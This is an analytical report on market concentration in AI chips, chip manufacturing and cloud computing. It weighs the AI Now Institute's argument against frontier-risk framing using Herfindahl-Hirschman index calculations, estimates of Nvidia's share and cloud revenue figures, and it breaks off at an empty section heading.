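# Evidence on the concentration of AI chips, cloud and computing power, and its use against frontier-risk framing

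## The critics' claim and the industry it describes

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running in parallel, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more of them. People in the field use "compute" to mean the chips, the software that drives them and the data centres that house them. A handful of companies supply most of it. Since 2023 a loose group of researchers and campaigners has argued that governments should treat this concentration as the central problem of AI, and that worry about future AI systems causing a catastrophe or even human extinction gets in the way of doing so. This worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Frontier-risk framing" is shorthand for making it the main business of AI policy.

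### The critics and their publications

Much of the argument comes from the AI Now Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2017. Foundations fund it, and it takes no corporate money. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, is its chief advisor. In 2021 several of its people went to advise the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law. They were still there when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. This history matters a little for weighing the evidence because the institute cites the FTC as an outside authority. However, those staff had left about two years before the FTC published the study of AI partnerships that the institute now cites.

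*AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, April 2023) sets out the political case. "There is no AI without Big Tech" is a heading in the AI Now Institute's summary of the report, which likens AI start-ups to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rent their servers from the large firms and mostly compete to be bought by one. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West), published by the institute later in 2023, is a long guide to chips and data centres. It is probably the institute's most useful publication for readers who want the facts before the political programme. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) extends the case to work, public services and energy, in a much angrier tone.

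Critics argue that large-scale AI needs compute in quantities that only a few suppliers can provide, so those suppliers decide who gets to build AI and on what terms. They say the same companies also tend to hold the data and the software through which AI reaches customers, so new AI firms strengthen the established ones. In their view, public debate about future catastrophe leaves this power unexamined. The AI Now Institute argues that such debate may even add to that power by advertising the products as all-powerful and feeding the idea of an arms race with China. When Elon Musk and other technologists called for a pause in AI training in 2023, Myers West said, in remarks the AI Now Institute republished, that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts" from the regulation and enforcement people need now.

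The critics' account of the industry has changed over time. In 2023 the main concern was scarcity, as Nvidia's best chips had long waiting lists. By 2025 some exclusive deals between cloud companies and AI developers had loosened, and the AI Now Institute was describing "mutual dependence" between them and putting more weight on routes to customers, such as Google's search engine and Microsoft's office software. It also argued that the big cloud firms gain whether compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, or becomes cheap, because their own costs fall and demand grows. That may well be right, but a claim that holds in both cases is hard to test with data on the cost of compute. Evidence against it would have to come from elsewhere, such as AI developers moving freely between clouds, or new cloud companies growing without business from the big firms.

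*Artificial Power* also argues that AI is a financial bubble built on systems that often fail at basic tasks. The claim about basic tasks has aged badly in eighteen months, but the argument about concentration doesn't depend on it, because a few firms could dominate AI whether the technology is disappointing or spectacular.

Several other organisations make much the same case. Brennan and colleagues list among their contributors Barry Lynn and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in Washington, as well as Whittaker and two people from the American Economic Liberties Project, a similar campaign group. The Balanced Economy Project, also a campaign group, extends the argument to financiers in *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*, which introduces its 2026 report *Licensed to Loot*. It notes that the investment firm Blackstone disclosed more than $70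 billion of data-centre assets in 2024. The group wants governments to break up concentrated infrastructure and to halt approvals of large new data centres until regulation catches up. Some academics make a similar case. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, traces how Amazon, Microsoft and Google came to dominate AI infrastructure. Fernando van der Vlist, Anne Helmond and Fabian Ferrari call the same dependence on cloud companies "Big AI" in a study that the journal Big Data & Society (2024) summarised.

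Agreement among the campaigners is weak confirmation because many of the same people worked on these publications. Whittaker contributed to the April 2023 report, commented on the compute guide and contributed again in 2025, while Lynn and von Thun worked on both the guide and *Artificial Power*. Contributors do not necessarily agree with everything in a report, though. Those listed in 2025 include a member of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies severe risks from advanced models.

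### From chip design to applications

The supply chain begins with the companies that design accelerators, chips built for the parallel calculations of AI. Nvidia is the leading designer. Its accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images by doing many small calculations at once, a method that also suits AI models. In 2023 the AI Now Institute guide listed AMD and Intel as the only other designers of state-of-the-art GPUs. Nvidia keeps its lead partly through CUDA, its proprietary software for programming the chips. Developers know CUDA well and have built large libraries of code around it, so a team that switches to another company's chip has to rewrite code and learn new tools, even if the chip is as good.

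Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. When Vipra and Myers West wrote, TSMC was the only manufacturer of high-end chips for both Nvidia and AMD, so the two rivals were competing for capacity at the same factories. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them. Cost explains much of this concentration. A fabrication plant cost around $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023.

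Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent them out. Amazon Web Services is the leading firm. The main hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres worldwide, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer and mainly rent out accelerators. Little counting had been done, so the 2023 guide gives wide ranges of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide and about 325 to 1,400 that could host an AI supercomputer.

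Model developers, of which OpenAI is the best known, rent this capacity to train models and for inference, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it. Applications are the last stage of the chain. Microsoft is a leading firm at this stage, with the Copilot assistant in its office software. Smaller application companies usually pay for access to another company's model and, according to the guide, generally get that access through a contract with one of the large clouds.

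Several companies work at more than one stage. Google designs accelerators, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine, leaving only fabrication to others. Nvidia has expanded from chip design into cloud computing. It invested $100 million in CoreWeave, and it leased servers inside the data centres of Microsoft, Google and Oracle to rent them out again at a premium. Ramzanali (2025) observed that by late 2025 Nvidia was also becoming one of OpenAI's largest investors, while OpenAI was acquiring a stake in AMD.

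Suppliers and buyers in this chain have power over each other. Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, lists the availability of GPUs as a risk factor in its annual report. Nvidia has reason to fear customers who design their own chips, and the guide interprets Nvidia's early deliveries to CoreWeave as an attempt to create competition among its buyers.

### Market definition and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

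A market share is one firm's sales as a percentage of all sales in a market, though analysts sometimes use units or capacity instead. The firm's own sales are usually easy to establish, but the total is harder because it depends on which products are counted as part of the market. Google, for example, uses many of its accelerators itself. An analyst who counts only the chips that designers sell to other companies will find a higher share for Nvidia than one who includes Google's in-house chips, even if both use the same data.

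The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the merger guidelines that the department and the FTC issued in 2023, describes the common method competition authorities use to define a market, the hypothetical monopolist test. Officials imagine that a single profit-seeking firm sells every product in a candidate group. They ask whether that firm would raise the price of at least one product by a small but significant amount, often five per cent, or worsen its quality or service to a similar degree. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the group, the group is too narrow to be a market.

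An example shows what "would not pay" means. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make. If the seller raises the price to $105, it earns $55 on each chip instead of $50, so it can lose one sale in eleven, about nine per cent, before its profits fall. Officials call this the critical loss and compare it with the loss of sales they expect.

The test can identify several valid markets, since a narrow market may sit inside a broader one. According to the guidelines, people in business also use the word "market" more loosely than the law does. Many of the market shares cited in the AI debate come from industry analysts, who tend to define markets by the data available to them, and these shares do not establish that a legal market exists.

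Once there is a market, the usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, also part of the 2023 set, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market with five equal competitors counts as highly concentrated, which is a lower bar than the phrase might suggest.

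The guidelines are for judging mergers. If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. A firm with 20 per cent of the market that buys one with 5 per cent therefore adds 200 points. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence. If a market became concentrated without any merger, its HHI may reach 5,000 without any firm having broken the law.

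These thresholds have changed with policy. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the 2010 guidelines set the presumption at an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200. The 2023 version returned to the 1982 figures, and it was unclear how much weight courts would give to market structure alone. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff that they largely restated earlier versions and case law. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reports that an FTC lawyer said the guidelines helped the agency with AI mergers in particular.

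The HHI cannot be calculated from a combined market share, the kind of figure campaigners most often quote. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), an article on the work of the economist Cecilia Rikap, puts the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at around 65 per cent of the world's public cloud. If the three have equal shares and small firms hold the rest, the HHI is a little over 1,400, below the American threshold. If the three instead hold 45, 10 and 10 per cent, the HHI is above 2,200.

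The index also measures one stage of the supply chain at a time, whereas much of what the AI Now Institute objects to happens between stages. When a chip designer with no cloud business buys into a cloud company, the HHI doesn't change, because 2*ab* is zero. Regulators can still object to such deals on other grounds, as the FTC did when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm, partly because it feared Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology. The institute's main proposals, which include separating cloud companies from chip design and from model development, could leave the HHI at every stage roughly unchanged. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* goes further and describes control of the technology ecosystem "beyond ownership", which no index built from sales could detect.

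### Concentration, market power and dependence

A market is concentrated when it has few sellers. A firm has market power when it can keep prices or terms worse for customers than competition would allow. A buyer is dependent when it has no practical alternative to its supplier. These conditions often occur together, and writers use the terms interchangeably, but any one can exist without the others.

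A market with only two cloud companies is concentrated, but if both have idle servers and offer identical services, they might compete prices down to cost and have little market power. A business that has written all its software around one provider's database is in a worse position, because that provider may be able to raise its price even if ten other clouds want the customer. A dependent customer can also get very good terms. According to Vipra and Myers West, cloud companies sell compute to large AI research labs at deep discounts to gain market share. Such a lab might be unable to leave and still pay less than anyone else, and it could not tell from its current bill whether the supplier plans to recover the discount later.

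Dependence can also be mutual. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, while OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. CoreWeave depended on Microsoft as a customer. Some dependence is a problem even when the price is fair. Ramzanali calls cloud computing an essential utility, and paying a fair rate doesn't help a hospital that loses its records in an outage.

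The critics often offer evidence of one condition as proof of another. Jacobin sets the 65 per cent figure beside the claim that most companies and states that tried to do without the three clouds gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. The figure measures concentration, so the claim about dependence would need its own evidence, such as a count of who tried and what happened. The 2023 guide repeats, with sensible caution, Google's boast that 70 per cent of generative AI start-ups use its cloud. Even if the figure is exact, it measures use, and a start-up can use Google's cloud and Amazon's at once. The Balanced Economy Project offers better evidence when it cites the UK competition authority, because it pairs the shares of the two largest cloud providers with the authority's finding that barriers keep customers from switching.

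The guide also infers market power from scarcity, but a sudden jump in demand produces queues and high prices in a competitive market too, until suppliers catch up. Vipra and Myers West offer stronger evidence when they cite Nvidia's high margins. American officials read high margins as a sign that a firm's customers do not respond much to price, which bears directly on market power. But in 2023, in the middle of a shortage, Nvidia's margins could have come from either the shortage or market power. Margins that stayed high after supply had caught up would be much harder to explain without market power.

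## Market shares in AI chips and chip manufacturing

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was still 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Cloud companies were building data centres faster than the supply of chips was growing, so a shortage of chips may explain the high margin. But a shortage should raise prices for every seller of AI chips. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means roughly "Nvidia's moat under siege", puts Nvidia's margin about 20 percentage points above that of its closest competitor. A gap that size probably comes from something particular to Nvidia, such as better chips, its software or its hold on manufacturing capacity.

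Nvidia's market share is harder to establish than its margin. Estimates published in 2026 range from about 60 to 90 per cent, mostly because analysts count different things.

### The AI Now Institute's 2023 figures

The AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?*, the main text of the 2023 guide, describes Nvidia as the undisputed leader in state-of-the-art AI chips, with its nearest competitors at least a year behind. It gives no figure for Nvidia's share of that market, but puts AMD's share of the market for consumer graphics chips, which people mostly buy for games, at 20 per cent. By contrast, AMD's share of new AI computing capacity was still only about 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

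The guide's $1.4 trillion figure for the global semiconductor market is wrong for 2023. Its footnote cites a market research report with 2029 in the title, so the number is almost certainly a forecast. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, counted worldwide sales of about $570 billion in 2022 and less than $530 billion in 2023. The mistake barely affects the argument about concentration, which doesn't depend on the size of the whole industry.

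The AI Now Institute's guide put TSMC's share of revenue from the "leading node", the most advanced generation of production, at 70 to 80 per cent, with Samsung and Intel about a year behind. That share alone implies an HHI of at least 4,900 to 6,400. The guide is inconsistent about TSMC's lead. According to one passage, both Samsung and TSMC made 3-nanometre chips "with varying success", but according to another, only TSMC could make them. It is safer to quote the guide's narrower claim that TSMC alone made the high-end chips of both Nvidia and AMD. The guide also describes ASML as the "primary" maker of the most advanced lithography machines in one place and as the only maker in another. ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

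### Memory, fabrication and lithography

Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, found in *Artificial Intelligence* that concentration in the AI supply chain rises towards the physical inputs. Akimitsu used 2025 market figures and calculated or collected a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for as many stages of the chain as possible.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
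|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | none given |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | none given |

High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks beside the accelerator and feeds it data. Akimitsu credits the index for it to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, and names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only suppliers. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent reproduce the index exactly:

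57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

The arithmetic is correct, so the figure is as reliable as Counterpoint's estimate of the three firms' sales. Shares in this market also change from quarter to quarter.

The 86 per cent figure for accelerators has much weaker support. A note to Akimitsu's table attributes it to "analyst estimates" without naming an analyst, while the text cites a 2021 study of the semiconductor supply chain, which can't be the source of a 2025 market share. Neither the table nor the text specifies whether the figure measures revenue, chips or computing capacity. It falls within the range of other estimates but can't be treated as independent confirmation of them.

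The 92 per cent figure for leading-edge fabrication also comes from the 2021 study, although the table dates it 2025. It is Taiwan's share rather than TSMC's, and it predates TSMC's production of advanced chips in Arizona. The AI Now Institute's older range would be more useful to a competition authority because it describes a company.

Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a working accelerator, may be a more important bottleneck than fabrication. TSMC dominates both, so a chip designer that found another company to fabricate its chips might still need TSMC to package them. Akimitsu's concentration index of 8,100 for packaging is the square of TSMC's 90% share. It is a minimum because it omits the other firms' squared shares, which could add at most 100 points.

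Akimitsu argues that dependence on the minerals at the start of the chip supply chain threatens supply more than price. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price would barely affect that cost, but an export ban could stop production.

This reasoning would not apply to memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI development, estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce and that high-bandwidth memory costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte. The B200 has roughly 190 gigabytes, so memory accounts for about 30 to 60 per cent of the production cost. If the three suppliers raised their prices by 20 per cent, the chip would cost 6 to 12 per cent more to make.

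### Nvidia's share by different measures

Analysts can measure a company's share of the AI chip market by chips shipped, revenue or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip designed in-house, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from chip specifications, and real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

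Shares of Nvidia's chip sales over the same period differ depending on whether they are measured by units, revenue or computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding versions made for China. Blackwell therefore made up 37 per cent of the units. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, it brought in 44 per cent of the revenue, roughly $100 billion against $126 billion for Hopper. A Blackwell chip performs more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, so Blackwell made up more than half of the computing capacity.

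Chip sales figures can mislead when sources count in different units, even if they agree on what was shipped. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang announced sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately. Epoch AI counts each package once, which gives 3 million.

Revenue shares are biased in a different way, because a company with a higher margin gets a larger share for the same amount of hardware. Suppose Nvidia and Google each obtain a million equally fast chips that cost $6,400 apiece to make. Nvidia sells its chips for $25,600 each, a 75 per cent margin. Google buys its chips for $12,800 each from a manufacturing partner that takes a 50 per cent margin. Nvidia's share is then half by units and capacity but two-thirds by spending. The 50 per cent margin is an assumption, but the same bias affects Epoch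 AI's cost data, which value Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay and Google's TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom, which turns its designs into finished chips.

Market shares depend most on whether Google and Amazon are counted. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, part of a sponsored series of graphics, gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025. It uses the same unit as Epoch AI and covers the same main designers, so the numbers are very likely Epoch AI's. The last column below recalculates the shares without Google and Amazon, which were designing chips mainly for their own data centres.

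| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share of all five | Share without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 89.2% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | – |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | – |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| **HHI** | | about 4,800 | about 8,000 |

Leaving in-house chips out of the total raises Nvidia's share by almost 24 points, even when the underlying data and period are the same. This accounts for most of the disagreement among published estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives Nvidia over 60 per cent of total computing capacity, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives it about three-fifths of AI computing power. Huxiu gives it about 90 per cent of accelerators, which is consistent with leaving out in-house chips. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, reports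 industry estimates of around 80 per cent for high-end data-centre chips, which may reflect a partial count of in-house chips or just rounding by different analysts.

Epoch AI's estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Nvidia's share would be 59 per cent if Google's true figure were 1.5 times higher than the one in the table, and 71 per cent if it were 1.5 times lower. With any of these shares, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is far above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration.

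Which column is right depends on whether customers could switch to the other chips if Nvidia raised its prices. In 2023 AI developers could rent TPUs from Google's cloud but couldn't buy them, and rival cloud companies could in practice do neither, so it was reasonable to leave TPUs out. Huxiu reports that by August 2026 Google and Amazon were both selling their chips to outside customers. The broader count so looks more appropriate now than when the AI Now Institute was writing, at least for buyers large enough to use chips other than Nvidia's.

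### CUDA and the cost of switching

Smaller buyers often can't switch from Nvidia's chips to another company's, mainly because of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Researchers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of mathematical operations. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a short program that spreads the calculation across the chip's many small processors. Nvidia and its users have spent years writing and tuning kernels in CUDA. A different chip needs its own kernels, and a model with an unusual operation may run slowly, or not at all, until somebody writes one for it. The team must also check that the model still gives the right answers and find the new chip's faults itself.

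Most of the cost of moving away from CUDA is one-off, whereas the savings from cheaper chips grow with the size of the order. Suppose the move costs $20 million in engineering work and saves $5,000 per chip. A company that needs 1,000 chips would save only $5 million and should stay with Nvidia, while one that needs 100,000 would save $500 million and should switch if it can get the chips.

The pattern of use fits this account well. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from the venture capital firm Air Street Press, counts the chips that researchers name in AI papers. It projects that Nvidia will have about 91 per cent of mentions in 2026, up slightly from 2025, and that AMD's share will nearly double to about 1 per cent. The largest developers buy a different mix of chips. In contracts that disclose electrical capacity, OpenAI has committed to 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and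 16 gigawatts of other companies' chips, and Anthropic to 1 gigawatt and 5 gigawatts respectively. The papers are a poor guide to chip use by those developers, who publish less of their best work, but they are decent evidence about universities and smaller companies.

In 2023, CUDA's advantage looked as though it might shrink. PyTorch already worked on several kinds of chip, OpenAI had released an open-source alternative called Triton, and software from the start-up MosaicML was getting AMD's chips close to Nvidia's performance. The AI Now Institute reported these developments but still expected switching costs to remain at least moderately high. The evidence in the papers supports that forecast for ordinary researchers. For the biggest developers, CUDA seems to make switching chips more expensive without preventing it.

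### How Nvidia allocates scarce chips

When chips are scarce, delivery time matters as well as price, because a cloud company that receives the newest accelerators six months late may lose customers in the meantime. According to the AI Now Institute, some observers in 2023 believed that Nvidia was giving its largest allocations to smaller cloud companies and limiting supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had or were planning their own chips. CoreWeave, one of the smaller companies, had early access to Nvidia's H100 in November 2022. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, later agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs from CoreWeave in a deal potentially worth billions of dollars.

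The guide relies on press reports for this. Nvidia may have been penalising customers that threatened to compete with it, or it may just have wanted more competition among its buyers, as the guide suggests. Either would weaken the large cloud providers' bargaining position, but only penalties would discourage a company from designing its own chip.

Sales figures show that Nvidia still sold heavily to the big companies. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry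 and other businesses, and had grown by 195 per cent in a year. The growth rates imply that hyperscale sales rose by about 70 per cent. Nvidia's customer base is therefore broadening quickly, but the totals don't show whether Nvidia deliberately allocated more chips to the newer buyers or their demand was stronger.

The early deliveries of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest system, are a better test of the penalty theory. According to secwatch.observer, it was shipping to Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Google has by far the most successful in-house accelerator, so Nvidia was evidently not withholding its newest product from every customer that competes with it. Amazon's absence from the list could fit the theory, since Amazon also makes its own chips.

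Nvidia's purchases from its suppliers may now matter more to rivals than its choice of customers. Its supply commitments rose in one quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its quarterly revenue. These commitments give Nvidia an early claim on manufacturing capacity and components that AMD and Google also need. They also help suppliers pay for new factories, but would be a heavy burden for Nvidia if demand fell.

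### Rival chips in late 2026

Google has the largest share of the market after Nvidia. Its TPUs provide about three-quarters of its own computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, whereas the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. In 2026, Google began selling TPUs to outside companies such as Anthropic, which could previously only rent them. Amazon has also begun to sell its chips, mainly Trainium, but in late 2025 it shipped less than a quarter as much computing capacity as Google.

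This competition partly counts against the AI Now Institute's argument, because it reduces concentration in chip design and gives large AI developers a real alternative to Nvidia. Yet much of the share that Nvidia has lost belongs to companies that already run two of the three largest clouds. Manufacturing also remains as concentrated as before because, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom places the orders for Google's TPUs with TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips.

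AMD is the main alternative to Nvidia among companies without a cloud business of their own. Huxiu reported in August 2026 that AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion. That figure includes ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. Nvidia's total revenue in roughly the same quarter was about $96 billion. AMD's prospects look better than its current sales, since 6 of the 16 gigawatts that OpenAI has contracted from companies other than Nvidia are for AMD chips. The other 10 are for a custom chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. Air Street Press notes that most of that capacity was still only under contract in July 2026, and the custom chip had yet to ship in volume.

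Huang resigned in November 2026. The Information reported in *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* that AMD and other smaller rivals had started to win customers before then. It expected the resignation to encourage more customers to look elsewhere.

About 150 companies worldwide are developing AI chips. Many start-ups focus on inference, where a chip can succeed without being good at training. Results so far have been modest. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training into inference. Groq, an inference specialist and the start-up whose chips appear most often in AI papers, is no longer a rival because Nvidia acquired it in December 2025, according to Air Street Press.

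Huawei's Ascend chips have changed the market mostly inside China, where American export controls keep out Nvidia's best products. Chinese customers provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but Nvidia assumes no revenue from selling them data-centre processors in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. Koh reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and is working with Huawei on programming tools for them. If the tools become good enough for other developers to adopt, they could weaken Nvidia's CUDA software platform more than the chips themselves do. Huawei wants to compete abroad, but for now it sells mainly to Chinese customers, so its growth lowers Nvidia's share of the world market without giving most buyers elsewhere another supplier.

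## Cloud market shares and ownership of AI computing capacity

Many AI developers rent AI chips instead of buying them, so the number of companies with capacity to rent out matters most to them. Amazon earns the most from cloud services, but Google owns the most AI chips. OpenAI owns very few, yet at the end of 2025 it probably used more computing capacity than any other developer of frontier models. Revenue, ownership and use are separate measures of a company's position, but people often quote a figure for one as if it also measured the others.

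### Shares of cloud revenue

Most cloud market share figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that estimates each quarter what businesses worldwide spend on cloud infrastructure. According to the latest figures, in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), businesses spent $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon received 26 per cent of this spending, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, a combined 61 per cent.

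Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) defines the market as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processing, storage and networking; platform as a service, which adds databases and programming tools; and hosted private cloud, which a provider runs for a single customer. The shares therefore cover a retailer's stock database as well as the training of an AI model. Epoch AI thinks the same three companies almost certainly lead in AI cloud services too, but their shares there could be quite different.

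Haranas also lists shares for the smaller firms, so it's possible to work out the HHI almost completely.

| Company | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve other firms | about 1 each | 12 |
| **Total** | **about 90** | **1,358** |

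Firms too small for the list share the remaining 10 per cent or so of the market, and the squares of their shares can add at most about 10 points to the HHI. Synergy rounds market shares to whole numbers, which could move the HHI by about 60 points either way. Even allowing for both, the HHI is well below the American threshold of 1,800.

Akimitsu arrived at a similar figure of 1,410, with 63 per cent for the top three, but didn't square the smaller firms' shares. The paper's rule is to square only the shares of firms that its source reports individually. The shares in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which are for the third quarter of 2025, reproduce the index from three firms alone:

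29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

(The rounded shares add up to 62, but Synergy gives the total as 63.) This index leaves out the small firms, so it is a minimum, like Akimitsu's figure for packaging, but including them would raise it only slightly. Alibaba, the largest firm outside the top three, had about 4 per cent at the time. Even if nine firms of that size had split the rest of the market, they would have added only about 145 points.

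Three firms can therefore take most of a market's revenue and still leave it below the 1,800 threshold. Three equal firms with a combined share of *S* per cent contribute *S*²/3 to the index, so they would need about 73.5 per cent of the market between them to reach 1,800 on their own. A single firm would need about 42.4 per cent.

The threshold can also miss the kind of merger that worries the AI Now Institute, in which a cloud giant buys a young rival. If Amazon bought CoreWeave, the HHI would rise by 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points but stay below 1,500, and Amazon would have 28 per cent of the market, so American officials would not presume that the deal harmed competition. They would presume harm if Microsoft bought Google's cloud business, because the HHI would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points to almost 2,000.

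The three companies' combined share is higher in public cloud alone, where customers share a provider's infrastructure. Synergy put it at 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, against 63 per cent when it included private cloud. Jacobin's figure of around 65 per cent for public cloud is consistent with this. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* mistakenly gave 67 per cent as their share of the whole market, although the shares it listed for the three companies add up to 63 per cent. If the three divide public cloud in the same proportions as the wider market, their shares alone give an HHI of about 1,590. Shares also differ in national markets, and the British and European competition authorities rely on their own figures.

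The three companies' combined share has barely changed since the third quarter of 2023, when it was 61 per cent. It rose to 63 per cent two years later and was back at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Changes that small could be partly due to rounding. The companies' individual shares have changed more. Over the past year Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three, which is some evidence that customers, or at least new spending, can move between the large clouds.

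Some newcomers have also grown quickly. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in 2026, and Anthropic both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter. But Anthropic is imperfect evidence of new competition because it runs its service on capacity rented from Amazon and Google. Some of what customers pay Anthropic goes to those two companies, and Synergy may well be counting that money twice.

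Profits are better evidence of market power than the HHI. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 39 per cent, up from about 35 per cent a year earlier. Google Cloud's margin rose from 24 to 36 per cent. Competition should eventually reduce margins this high.

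However, the cloud companies earned these profits during a shortage, as Nvidia did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in the hourly price of renting a GPU at around 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Operating profit also makes a company that has just bought a lot of chips look better off, because accountants spread the cost of the chips over several years.

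Google claims that 70 per cent of generative AI start-ups use its cloud, a figure the AI Now Institute repeated with caution. Even in late 2026, after its best year, Google had only 16 per cent of cloud revenue. Both figures could be true, since a start-up that runs one small project on Google's cloud counts towards the 70 per cent as much as one that spends millions there. Nobody can infer much about concentration from the claim without knowing which start-ups Google counted or how much of their spending it received.

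### Ownership of AI chips

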